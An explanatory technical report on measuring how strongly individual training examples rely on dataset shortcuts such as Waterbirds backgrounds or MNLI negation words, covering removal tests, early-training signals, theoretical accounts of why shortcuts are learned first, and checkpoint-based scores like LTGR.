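# Measuring how strongly a training example relies on dataset shortcuts from early training signals

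## What a shortcut score for one training example measures

A neural network classifier can predict the right label by using a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Many researchers call shortcuts spurious features or biases. A shortcut score is a number that measures how strongly one training example relies on a shortcut. Most methods compute it from signals early in training, because networks often learn shortcuts before they learn the task itself.

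The usual example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built from bird photographs in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut each bird out of its original picture and pasted it onto a new background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a rule based only on the background classifies 95% of the training images correctly. The background is the shortcut, and the bird is the core feature, meaning the feature that determines the label and keeps predicting it when the data change.

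A gull over the ocean is a shortcut-aligned example, because its shortcut points to its true label. An example is shortcut-conflicting if its shortcut is missing or points to a wrong label, as with a gull in front of a bamboo forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds using the ratio $B(y,a) = P(a \mid y)/P(a)$, which compares how common a background $a$ is within class $y$ with how common it is in the whole dataset. Groups with a ratio above 1 are aligned, and those below 1 are conflicting. From the counts above, the ratio for waterbirds is roughly 3.7 on water and 0.07 on land. Computing the ratio requires group labels, which are annotations of the shortcut feature in each example.

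For each image, the network outputs one raw number per class, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The loss measures how far those probabilities are from the true label. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class, so a network that splits its probability evenly between two classes has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples. Each iteration computes the loss on a small batch of examples and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, which takes about 37 iterations on Waterbirds with the batches of 128 images that Sagawa and colleagues used. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training.

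After 300 epochs of standard training, Sagawa and colleagues' image network labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and shortcut feature where it did worst, was 60.0%. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on average and zero in its worst group, so the network had learned a good deal about birds. With the same settings but only one epoch of training, the network labelled 7.1% of its worst training group correctly. This fits simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to learn simple features before complex ones.

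### Presence, reliance and influence

Strictly speaking, an example does not rely on anything; a model does. The phrase "how strongly this example relies on a shortcut" can stand for any of three questions, and papers often merge them:

- Presence: does the example contain a shortcut?
- Reliance: does the model's prediction on the example rest on the shortcut?
- Influence: does training on the example teach the model the shortcut?

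Presence depends only on the data. Reliance depends on the example and a single model checkpoint, and influence depends on the example and a whole training run.

The picture of the gull in front of the bamboo forest contains the background feature, which points to the wrong label. Suppose that after one epoch the network classifies the gull as a landbird, but would classify it as a waterbird with ocean in place of the forest. The prediction then relies on the shortcut. But the loss on this image is high, and the update that lowers it weakens the link between forest and landbird, so training on the image counteracts the shortcut. By the last epoch the network labels the gull correctly, perhaps because it has memorised the picture, and its reliance on the background has changed even though the image is the same.

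In real data, too, a model may not rely on a shortcut that is present. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, searched MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, for surface patterns that correlate with a label. They then edited each pattern out of a sample of pairs to see whether a trained model's prediction changed. Of ten patterns, the language model BERT relied on nine and its successor RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same pairs. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence combined with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its associated label by about ten, yet neither model showed reliance on it. A null result in such a test does not rule out a small or uncertain effect, but the difference between the two models is hard to explain from the data alone.

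Part of the confusion lies in the definitions. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in circulation: a feature that works on familiar data and fails when the distribution shifts, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes can break. Their own definition compares two features by way of a model's behaviour on pairs of inputs. Applied to Waterbirds, one set of pairs shows the same class of bird on different backgrounds, and another shows different classes on the same background. For each set they take

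$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{the model gives both the same label}\} - \mathbf{1}\{\text{both have the same true label}\}\big].$$

The shortcut bias is half the difference between the two values, $(S_{\text{same background}} - S_{\text{same bird}})/2$. A model that uses only the background scores $1$ on the same-background pairs and $-1$ on the same-bird pairs, so its bias is $1$. A model that uses only the bird scores $0$ on both, so its bias is $0$. This definition counts a background as a shortcut only if the model relies on it. This report instead separates the presence of a shortcut from a model's reliance on it. The water is a shortcut because of how the dataset pairs it with the label, whether or not a given network uses it.

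Influence also has a reference answer, which is what changes when the model is retrained without the example. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) uses this kind of retraining as ground truth on CelebA, a dataset of faces, but it leaves out a stage of training rather than an example. Retraining without each Waterbirds image in turn would take 4,795 more training runs. One can't infer influence from group sizes instead, because a few examples with an easy shortcut and a hard core feature can be enough to make a model depend on the shortcut, as Fazla and Hashemi (2026) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*.

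### The removal test

For reliance there is a more practical reference quantity. Remove or swap the shortcut, keep everything else in the example, and measure how the model's output changes. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write it as

$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q}),$$

where $x$ is the image, $x^{\setminus q}$ is the same image without the cue $q$, and $z_c$ is the logit of the class $c$ that the model predicts on the original. If a gull over the ocean has a waterbird logit of 4.0, and the same gull without the ocean has 1.5, then $\Delta_q$ is 2.5 and the prediction rested partly on the water. The label may well be "waterbird" both times.

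Counting only the cases where the predicted label flips can miss reliance on a shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows in a simplified linear model that two shortcuts can together outweigh the core feature even though flipping either one alone changes no prediction. Flipping either one still changes the logit, so measuring that change detects reliance on both.

In Alavi's linear model, flipping a given shortcut changes the logit by the same amount for every example, whichever way the shortcut points. Reliance on the shortcut is therefore equally strong across the dataset, and a per-example score can only distinguish its direction. Where examples do differ in strength of reliance, the difference must come from something the linear model leaves out, such as backgrounds that vary in strength or a network that relies more on the water when the bird is small.

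The score depends on which class's logit it follows and on what replaces the background. For a gull that the network misclassifies as a landbird, $\Delta_q$ follows the landbird logit, so a positive value means that the forest background supported the mistake. A test that followed the true class would usually give the opposite sign. Removing an ocean background takes away support for "waterbird", and replacing it with a forest also adds evidence against that class.

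A large $\Delta_q$ does not by itself show that the model uses the shortcut too much. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built synthetic data with one core feature and one shortcut, neither perfectly predictive. When the two features are correlated, even the optimal classifier relies partly on the shortcut, so they subtract the optimal classifier's reliance from the trained network's. On natural data the optimal classifier is unknown, so this subtraction cannot be done.

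The removal test can rarely be run either. Someone has to know what the shortcut is, and the training data alone can't establish this. Alavi notes, from earlier work, that two causal accounts can fit the same training distribution and disagree about which feature is stable. The test also needs an edited copy of the example. Waterbirds images were pasted together from parts, so their backgrounds can be swapped exactly, but an ordinary photograph of a face has no separate parts to swap.

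Text is even harder. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that nobody observes the counterfactual sentence, so a person must at least read the altered examples. Ravuru and Srivastava automate the work, using one language model to write a minimal edit and another to check whether it preserves the meaning. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. Yet an edit that deletes a negation may also change the sentence's length or tone, and they often remove several patterns at once. They therefore treat the measured shift as an upper bound on what any single pattern contributes.

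### Signals from training as a substitute

Researchers therefore use quantities that training already produces, such as errors, losses and logits at successive checkpoints. According to *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), the common substitute for missing group labels is the set of training examples that the model misclassifies. A model that relies on a shortcut is expected to fail on examples where the shortcut is absent. But a network that has fitted its training data perfectly, like the 300-epoch network on Waterbirds, makes no errors on that data, so the errors have to be taken from an earlier checkpoint. Choosing that checkpoint usually requires validation data with group labels, as Kumar (2026) observes in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, so the method usually still needs the kind of annotations it was meant to avoid.

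These signals directly measure example difficulty, meaning how late or with how much error a network learns an example, whatever the cause. The gull in the forest is difficult because its background is misleading. A blurred gull over the ocean may also be difficult, but not because of its background. Using difficulty as a shortcut score therefore assumes that the shortcut accounts for most of the variation in difficulty. When the removal test is feasible, it is one way to check this assumption.

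### Datasets that recur

Researchers test the scores mostly on datasets whose shortcuts they already know. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits with colour added as the shortcut. In the two-class version that Li and colleagues use, the label indicates whether the digit is below 5, and the colour is red or green. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with blond or dark hair as the label and gender as the shortcut. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. UrbanCars has images of city and country cars with two shortcuts, the scene behind the car and an object next to it, so researchers can use it to check whether a method that finds one shortcut misses the other.

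In MNLI (also MultiNLI), the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model can use negation words as a shortcut for predicting contradiction, and heavy word overlap between the sentences as a shortcut for predicting that the second follows from the first. HANS is a test set for the overlap shortcut and includes many pairs in which the sentences share words but the second does not follow from the first. In FEVER, the model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, and it can often predict the answer from the claim's wording alone. FEVER's Symmetric test sets pair each claim with evidence for it and evidence against it, so a model that reads only the claim can do no better than guess.

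### What people do with the scores

The simplest use of the score is auditing, where someone sorts the training set by score and inspects the highest-scoring examples. Auditing only requires the score to track whether a shortcut is present in an example.

Reweighting gives shortcut-conflicting examples more weight in the loss, or more copies in the training set. Kumar applies a fixed perturbation to the inputs of a fully trained model, flags the examples whose predictions flip, and uses them to rebalance Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. Label softening instead changes the shortcut-aligned examples. If an example has a high score, its training target is lowered, say from 1.0 to 0.8, so that growing confident through the shortcut reduces the loss by less. This only makes sense if the score measures reliance, since an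 example can contain the shortcut without the network depending on it.

For pruning, which drops examples altogether, the relevant measure is influence. Fazla and Hashemi report that standard training on a selected tenth of Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. But Dharmasiri and colleagues, who tested five scores and five selection rules on ten datasets, found less consistent benefits. Some selections that favoured difficult examples weakened the correlation between shortcut and label in the remaining data, but models trained on those data were not reliably more robust.

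## Evidence that shortcuts are learned first, and why

On the standard image datasets, where the shortcut is much simpler than the core feature, networks clearly learn the shortcut first. Researchers have checked this by testing partly trained networks on each feature separately, and have also derived the order mathematically for simple networks. The order can disappear when the two features are closer in complexity.

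### What networks respond to in the first epochs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, trained LeNet-5, a small five-layer image network, on a version of Colored MNIST with five classes. Each class contains two digits, and 99.5% of its training images have the same colour. Up to epoch 2, the network's output depended almost entirely on colour. Its outputs also formed separate groups for shortcut-aligned and shortcut-conflicting images. Within each class, the outputs for conflicting images split further by which other class's colour the images had.

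The correlation in this dataset is so strong that the network hardly learned the digit. After standard training, its average test accuracy was 20.1%, about chance for five classes, and its worst-group accuracy was zero. The experiment shows that the network learned colour early, but it gives little information about when the network learns the digit. In Li and colleagues' two-class version, colour dominated at the start of training and the digit became dominant later.

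On Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues showed a network the background and the bird separately. Its output for the background alone was nearly the same as for the full image, while its output for the bird alone was very different. Fazla and Hashemi made a similar comparison throughout the training of a ResNet-50. Every few epochs, they recorded the average logits for landbirds on land, the largest training group, using the full image, only the bird, and only the background. The background-only logits levelled off much sooner than the bird-only logits.

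Both comparisons use inputs unlike anything in the training set. A bird cut out of its picture may give a weak logit partly because its surroundings are blank, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size. Fazla and Hashemi's curves also average over one aligned group, so they don't show whether the network relied on the background for longer with some landbirds than with others, a difference that a per-example score is meant to capture.

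Yang and colleagues also found a naturally occurring shortcut. They trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on Restricted ImageNet, a set of ordinary photographs in nine broad classes, and inspected it at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. By epoch 8, the network had linked green leaves to the insect class and misclassified many frogs as insects. Heat maps of the image regions behind its predictions still highlighted the leaves at the end of training.

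On Waterbirds and CelebA, where the networks started from pretrained weights, the same separation appeared within one or two epochs. A pretrained network can already detect leaves or water and only has to connect them to a label. How early the separation appears therefore depends on the initial weights.

### Why the shortcut's contribution grows faster

Yang and colleagues derive the order from a simple model of the data. Each input is a sum

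$$x_i = v_c + v_s + \xi_i,$$

where $v_c$ is the core feature of class $c$, $v_s$ is a shortcut feature and $\xi_i$ is random noise. The features are vectors at right angles to each other, and the label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A two-layer network learns to predict the label by gradient descent on the squared error.

Hu and colleagues proved in 2020 that, early in training, a wide two-layer network behaves on its training data almost exactly like a linear model. Leaving out constants, its output for an input $x$ is therefore approximately $\beta_t \cdot x$, where $\beta_t$ is the vector of the linear model's weights after $t$ steps.

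Next comes the update. Gradient descent adds to the weights, for each example, the input multiplied by the remaining error. The outputs start near zero, so at first the remaining error is simply the label. Every step then adds nearly the same vector, and after $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$

$$\beta_t \approx \frac{\eta t}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i.$$

To find how strongly the network responds to a shortcut such as water, take the product $\beta_t \cdot v_s$. An example without water contributes nothing to it, because its features are at right angles to $v_s$. A waterbird on water contributes $+\lVert v_s\rVert^2$ and a landbird on water contributes $-\lVert v_s\rVert^2$, so the two cancel one for one. The core feature of the waterbird class occurs only in waterbirds, and nothing cancels. The result is Yang and colleagues' Theorem 4.1:

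$$f_t(v_s) \approx C\,t\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}, \qquad f_t(v_c) \approx C\,t\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}.$$

Here $n_{c,s}$ is the number of examples of class $c$ with the shortcut, $n_{c',s}$ is the number in the other class with the same shortcut, and $n_c$ is the size of class $c$. Both expressions share the constant $C$. Each feature's contribution grows in proportion to its squared magnitude times its net correlation with the label.

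Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, half of them waterbirds, with 95% of each class on its usual background. Water appears behind 475 waterbirds and 25 landbirds, so its factor is $(475-25)/1000 = 0.45$. The factor for the waterbird itself, which is the core feature, is $500/1000 = 0.5$. The core feature's correlation is only slightly better, so the shortcut leads if its squared magnitude is more than $0.5/0.45 \approx 1.11$ times that of the core feature.

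Suppose the squared magnitude is 2 for the background and 1 for the bird. Apart from noise and the common factor $Ct$, a waterbird on water has an output of $0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4$. A waterbird on land has an output of $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$, so the network misclassifies it. If the background's squared magnitude is also 1, the bird contributes more than the background, and the outputs are $0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95$ and $0.5 - 0.45 = 0.05$. The network now classifies both correctly, but their outputs are still far apart.

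The distance between the two outputs is $0.9\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2$ regardless of the core feature's strength, so a method that groups examples by their outputs, such as Yang and colleagues' SPARE, only needs this distance to be large compared with the noise. Looking for early misclassifications works only if the shortcut affects the output more than the core feature does. Yang and colleagues' corollary on separating the groups holds for all but a small fraction of examples.

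Theorem 4.1 assumes that the linear model also matches the network on isolated features, such as a colour without a digit. Hu and colleagues' result does not establish this, but Yang and colleagues checked it on Colored MNIST. The theorem also treats features as adding together, which real features rarely do so neatly. A pasted bird, for example, covers part of its background. In an image, "squared magnitude" also has only a loose meaning, such as how many pixels a feature occupies and how strongly they vary.

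### The same condition in other models

Fazla and Hashemi reach a similar condition by a different route. They write $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ for the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and $\alpha$ for the fraction of aligned examples. Their Theorem 1 assumes

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c.$$

With two equal classes, the shortcut's factor in Theorem 4.1 is $(2\alpha-1)/2$ and the core feature's is $1/2$. The shortcut therefore leads when $\lVert v_s\rVert^2(2\alpha-1) > \lVert v_c\rVert^2$. This is the same inequality as before, with squared magnitude as the measure of strength. When 95% of examples are aligned, $2\alpha-1$ is 0.9, so the shortcut must again be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. At 75% it must be more than twice as strong, and at 60% more than five times, so a weakly correlated shortcut may never lead.

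If the inequality holds, there is a period from the start of training in which the expected loss over random initial weights is below $\log 2$, the loss of a 50/50 prediction, for every aligned example and above it for every conflicting one. The theorem doesn't give the length of this period. Fazla and Hashemi also argue that the shortcut dominates scores accumulated over the whole of training. That may often be true, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

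The factor $2\alpha-1$ appears once more in a model where the features have no magnitude at all. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, used strings of $+1$s and $-1$s as inputs. In one version, the core feature is the parity of $c$ chosen positions, meaning the product of their values, and the shortcut is the parity of $s$ other positions. The fraction of strings on which the two agree is $\lambda$, which plays the role of $\alpha$. For a suitable set of neurons at the start of training, the ratio of the learning signal for the shortcut to that for the core feature is

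$$(2\lambda-1)\,\frac{\xi_{s-1}-\xi_{s+1}}{\xi_{c-1}-\xi_{c+1}}.$$

The numbers $\xi_k$ shrink by a factor of roughly the square root of the string's length for each additional position, so a parity over few positions has a far larger signal than a parity over many. Complexity therefore determines the strength of the signal here, as magnitude does in Yang and colleagues' model.

### How the early lead slows the core feature

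Once the network has learned the shortcut, it has less error left from which to learn the core feature. Qiu and colleagues calculate the size of this effect for a network that has learned the shortcut as well as possible and nothing else. With 95% of examples aligned, such a network gives 95% probability to the class that the shortcut indicates. The probability it still withholds from the true class is 0.05 on an aligned example and 0.95 on a conflicting one, and the average over the dataset is

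$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095.$$

Without a shortcut, the network would start from equal probabilities and the average would be 0.5. The shortcut reduces the signal for learning the core feature to 19% of that, or $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ in general. The two terms in the sum are equal, so the conflicting examples, 5% of the data, supply half of the remaining signal. This is one reason removing or reweighting a few of them can change a model so much.

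In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the shortcut delayed learning of the core feature only slightly until its correlation with the label passed a threshold, after which the time to learn the core feature rose sharply. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, however, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with the label in 99% of examples.

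On a finite dataset, a network can also reduce the error by memorising the few conflicting examples instead of learning what they have in common. Yang and colleagues give this as the reason networks with a small training error still have poor worst-group accuracy.

They also bound how much the core feature can contribute to the output at the point where the linear model has converged and the network begins to learn more complex functions. They define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as $R = \sigma/\lVert v\rVert$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the feature varies between examples. If the classes are balanced and the conflicting groups are small, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$ to the output on an aligned example. If the shortcut's ratio $R_s$ is a tenth of the core feature's ratio $R_c$, the limit is about 0.14, on a scale where the labels are $+1$ and $-1$.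 A feature's influence at this stage depends on how consistent it looks across examples, which favours a uniform patch of colour over a handwritten digit.

### Learning speed as a property of a kernel

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to describe the order of learning. For any two examples, the kernel measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In a very wide network the kernel stays constant during training, so one can predict the whole course of learning from it.

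The kernel's eigenvectors are patterns of output across the training set that the network learns independently of each other. With squared error, the part of the error along the $i$-th eigenvector shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\lambda_i$ is its eigenvalue (unrelated to Qiu and colleagues' $\lambda$). If one pattern has three times the eigenvalue of another, about 37% of the second pattern's error remains when the first's has fallen to 5%.

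What gives the shortcut a large eigenvalue is the number of examples that share it. Lim and colleagues consider a linear network and data in clusters, where cluster $k$ holds a share $\pi_k$ of the examples and has its centre at $\mu_k$. If the centres are at right angles to each other, the eigenvalue for a cluster's direction is

$$\lambda_k = \bar{\sigma}^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{\sigma}^2$ is the average variance within clusters. In the 1,000-image example, each aligned cluster has a share of 0.475 and each conflicting cluster a share of 0.025. With centres of length 1 and a variance of 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.575 and 0.125, so the network learns the aligned direction 4.6 times as fast. If the conflicting waterbirds lie close to the landbirds with the same background, the direction that separates them has a small eigenvalue too, and learning it takes longer still.

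Lim and colleagues tested the idea on real images with a score they call availability. For a set of labels $g$ and kernel matrix $K$ it is

$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F},$$

which is high if the labels line up with the eigenvectors that the network learns fastest. Using a pretrained ResNet-18 and 500 random training images, they found higher availability for shortcut labels than for the true labels on both Waterbirds and CelebA. But they had found the shortcut labels by looking for labels that matched the network's own test predictions, which makes some agreement unsurprising.

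A second test, which avoids this problem, used a small patch in the corner of MNIST digits as the shortcut. As the patch was enlarged from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels, the shortcut became more available to a two-layer network. However, the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

### Predictive features and available features

Hermann and colleagues distinguish two properties that can make a feature "strong". Its predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data. Its availability, in their broader sense, is how easily the network can extract it from the input. These correspond roughly to the factors in Theorem 4.1, with net correlation as predictivity and squared magnitude as one kind of availability.

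To vary predictivity and availability independently, they drew images with a circle and a square, used one shape's colour as the shortcut and the other's as the core feature, and changed the shapes' relative sizes. When both colours were equally predictive, ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape. With the circle's availability set to four times the square's, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was less predictive.

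In experiments on Waterbirds, the bird stayed 99% predictive of the label while the background's predictiveness varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background conflict fell far more steeply than it would for an optimal classifier. The background was then made less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour. Each change improved accuracy on the conflicting images, although none altered how well the background predicted the label. These measurements all come from trained networks, so they don't show when each feature was learned. They do confirm, by direct manipulation, the role of availability, which is the part of the theory that is hardest to measure in a photograph.

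They prove that a linear network is not biased towards available features, while a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a common nonlinear activation) is. This is compatible with the derivation above, in which Yang and colleagues explain the shortcut's early lead by treating the network as linear. In a linear model, a feature's magnitude affects how fast the model learns it early in training, but need not affect the solution the model ends with, which is what the proof is about.

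Lim and colleagues dispute how far the reassurance about linear networks goes, because Hermann and colleagues' proof assumes very little variation within each class. In their own cluster model, the final weight on a cluster's direction is, up to its sign,

$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\bar{\sigma}^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}.$$

In the 1,000-image example, with centres of length 1 and a variance of 0.001, the weights are 1.00 for the aligned cluster and 0.96 for the conflicting one, so the imbalance in the data has almost no lasting effect. With a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05. Real images vary a great deal within each group, so an early advantage for the shortcut is likely to partly persist in the trained network even without nonlinearity, which adds to the effect.

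### When the order is less clear

Qiu and colleagues found that how cleanly a network learns the shortcut before the core feature depends on how much the two differ in complexity. When the shortcut was a parity over 4 positions and the core feature a parity over 10, the network's predictions first matched the shortcut almost completely and only later matched the core feature. They then replaced the parities with staircase functions, which take the sign of a sum such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots$ A network learns such a function term by term, starting with the simplest. With 7 terms in the shortcut and 14 in the core feature, it learned parts of both at the same time.

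A snapshot of the network early in training then reflects a mixture of the two features. Qiu and colleagues applied SPARE and JTT, a method that flags the examples an early model misclassifies, to the staircase data and to a difficult dataset in which each image joins two pictures. They measured the overlap between the flagged examples and the truly conflicting ones as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. The best overlap was below 0.5. Both methods worked well on data that resembled the parity case.

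Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks, including Waterbirds, resemble the parity case because their shortcuts are much simpler than their core features. If so, the observations on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST come from cases that favour learning the shortcut first. Staircase functions are also artificial, but Qiu and colleagues point out that staircase learning curves look more like those of real datasets than parity curves do.

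Learning the core feature does not remove the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer to see whether the shortcut could still be read from its internal representation. When the shortcut was highly correlated with the label, it could still be read long after the network had learned the core feature. The shortcut gradually faded when it agreed with the label in about 60% of examples.

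Their explanation treats the output as a sum of two parts, $\gamma_c$ from the core feature and $\gamma_s$ from the shortcut. On an aligned example the parts add, and on a conflicting one they subtract, so the average loss is

$$-\lambda\log\phi(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)-(1-\lambda)\log\phi(\gamma_c-\gamma_s),$$

where $\phi$ converts an output into a probability. For 95% aligned data, the value of $\gamma_s$ that minimises this loss is 2.94 when the core feature contributes nothing, 1.75 when $\gamma_c$ is 2, and 1.49 when $\gamma_c$ is 5. Qiu and colleagues write that it goes to zero as $\gamma_c$ grows without limit. Minimising the expression gives a limit of $\tfrac12\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$ instead, which is about 1.47 here. Either way, for any confidence a network reaches in practice, the loss still rewards some use of the shortcut.

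How much the network relies on the shortcut also depends on the training settings. On two-class Colored MNIST, Li and colleagues found that adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, although the noise carried no information about the label. Smaller batches reduced the bias.

The paper explains the effect of noise by modeling the matrix of similarities between examples as a signal plus random noise of strength $\sigma$. A feature of strength $b$ can be recovered from the matrix's main directions only if $b$ exceeds $\sigma$, and the match between the recovered direction and the feature is then $1-\sigma^2/b^2$. With $\sigma = 1$, a shortcut of strength 2 keeps a match of 0.75, while a core feature of strength 0.9 is lost. Noise spread evenly over the input can therefore harm the weaker feature much more than the stronger one.

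They explain the effect of batch size with evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in a population according to their payoffs. They treat each training example as a player whose strategy is to strengthen either the part of the network that detects the shortcut or the part that detects the core feature. The player's payoff is the drop in its own loss. The game has two equilibria, one where every example strengthens the shortcut part and one where every example strengthens the core part. Training on the full dataset at every step favours the first equilibrium in the long run, while the randomness of small batches favours the second.

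The model is based on the assumption that the network contains two separate parts. Qiu and colleagues found this division among neurons in their synthetic tasks, but their evidence for it in image tasks is indirect. The measured effect of batch size is therefore better supported than the explanation. Whether or not the explanation is right, two runs on the same images with different batch sizes can differ in how long the shortcut dominates.

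### Changing the early period

Showing that the early period shapes what a network does later requires changing that period, not just observing that the network learns a shortcut first. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, using images that combined one of four shapes with one of four textures. The shape was the label and the texture was the shortcut. They tested the networks on conflict images, in which the shape and texture belong to different classes.

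After normal training with a highly predictive texture, a small convolutional network classified 89.4% of images correctly when shape and texture matched as in training. When they conflicted, its accuracy was only 5.6%, and it chose the texture's class 87.9% of the time. A second network of the same kind began training with random textures, so texture at first carried no information about the label. Its accuracy was 87.7% on matching images and 81.2% on conflicting ones.

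Park and colleagues also degraded the early images while leaving the texture predictive, but the networks still learned the shortcut. Two networks trained from the start on degraded CIFAR-10 images (small photographs in ten classes) with a perfectly predictive texture overlay had an average conflict accuracy of zero. Whether networks learned the shortcut depended on the correlation between texture and label in the early data, in line with the role of net correlation in Theorem 4.1.

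The protection did not last on CIFAR-10. Park and colleagues varied how often the overlay matched the label in the first phase of training, then continued training on data in which the shortcut was common. The table gives accuracy on conflict images, averaged over the two networks and three runs.

| Overlay matches label in first phase | Before the second phase | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
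|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, more of the benefit remained. After one epoch on shortcut-rich data, a small convolutional network had a conflict accuracy of 63.3% if texture had matched the label 25% of the time in the first phase, and 12.5% if it had matched 75% of the time. The CIFAR-10 networks had learned the objects much less well in the first phase, which may be why they switched to texture so quickly. A measurement of their shortcut reliance at the end of that phase would have been badly out of date one epoch later.

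## Comparing a model's explanations early and late in training

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, turned the order of learning into a score by comparing two checkpoints. For every training example, they estimated how much each word contributed to the prediction after the first epoch and again at the end of training. They combined this comparison with word counts from the dataset into a number between 0 and 1, which they call the shortcut degree.

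They trained BERT and the smaller DistilBERT on MNLI and FEVER and looked for lexical shortcuts. These are single words that occur unusually often with one label, such as "not" with contradiction in MNLI. Their training method, LTGR (long-tailed distribution guided regularizer), uses the score to make a model less confident on examples it may be solving with a shortcut.

### Words that occur with a label

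Local mutual information (LMI) measures how strongly the dataset ties a word $w$ to a label $y$:

$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}.$$

Here $p(w,y)$ is the share of all word occurrences that are $w$ in an example with label $y$, $p(y \mid w)$ is the share of $w$'s occurrences that have this label, and $p(y)$ is the label's overall share. The logarithm is positive if the word occurs with the label more often than expected by chance. The factor $p(w,y)$ gives frequent words more weight.

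*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used LMI to find giveaway phrases in FEVER, because ranking phrases by $p(y \mid w)$ alone favours rare ones. Suppose a label covers a third of a dataset. Leaving out a constant factor, a word that occurs ten times, always with that label, has an LMI of $10\log 3 \approx 11$. A word that occurs 1,000 times, half of them with the label, has an LMI of $500\log 1.5 \approx 203$. In FEVER, "to be" ranks above "unable to" for refuted claims, although only 50% of the occurrences of "to be" are in refuted claims, compared with nearly 90% for "unable to".

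Du and colleagues ranked all words by LMI for each label. A few words had high values, and a long tail had low ones. They defined the head of the distribution as the top 5% of words, which in their experience captured most shortcut words. The head consists mainly of stop words, negations, punctuation and numbers.

Some of these words are poor shortcuts. In the same imaginary dataset, a word that occurs 100,000 times, 35% of them with the label, gets a score of $35{,}000\log 1.05 \approx 1{,}700$, although it barely helps predict the label. *FaVIQ* (2021), which introduced another fact-checking dataset, reports that the word pairs with the highest LMI for supported FEVER claims include "is a", "of the" and "in the".

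### Words that contribute to a prediction

To estimate which words a model uses, Du and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It divides a model's output among the parts of its input. For an output $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, the contribution of input number $i$ is

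$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + r(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dr.$$

The input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. At each point, the gradient measures how much a small change in $x_i$ would change the output, and the integral averages these gradients. The contributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

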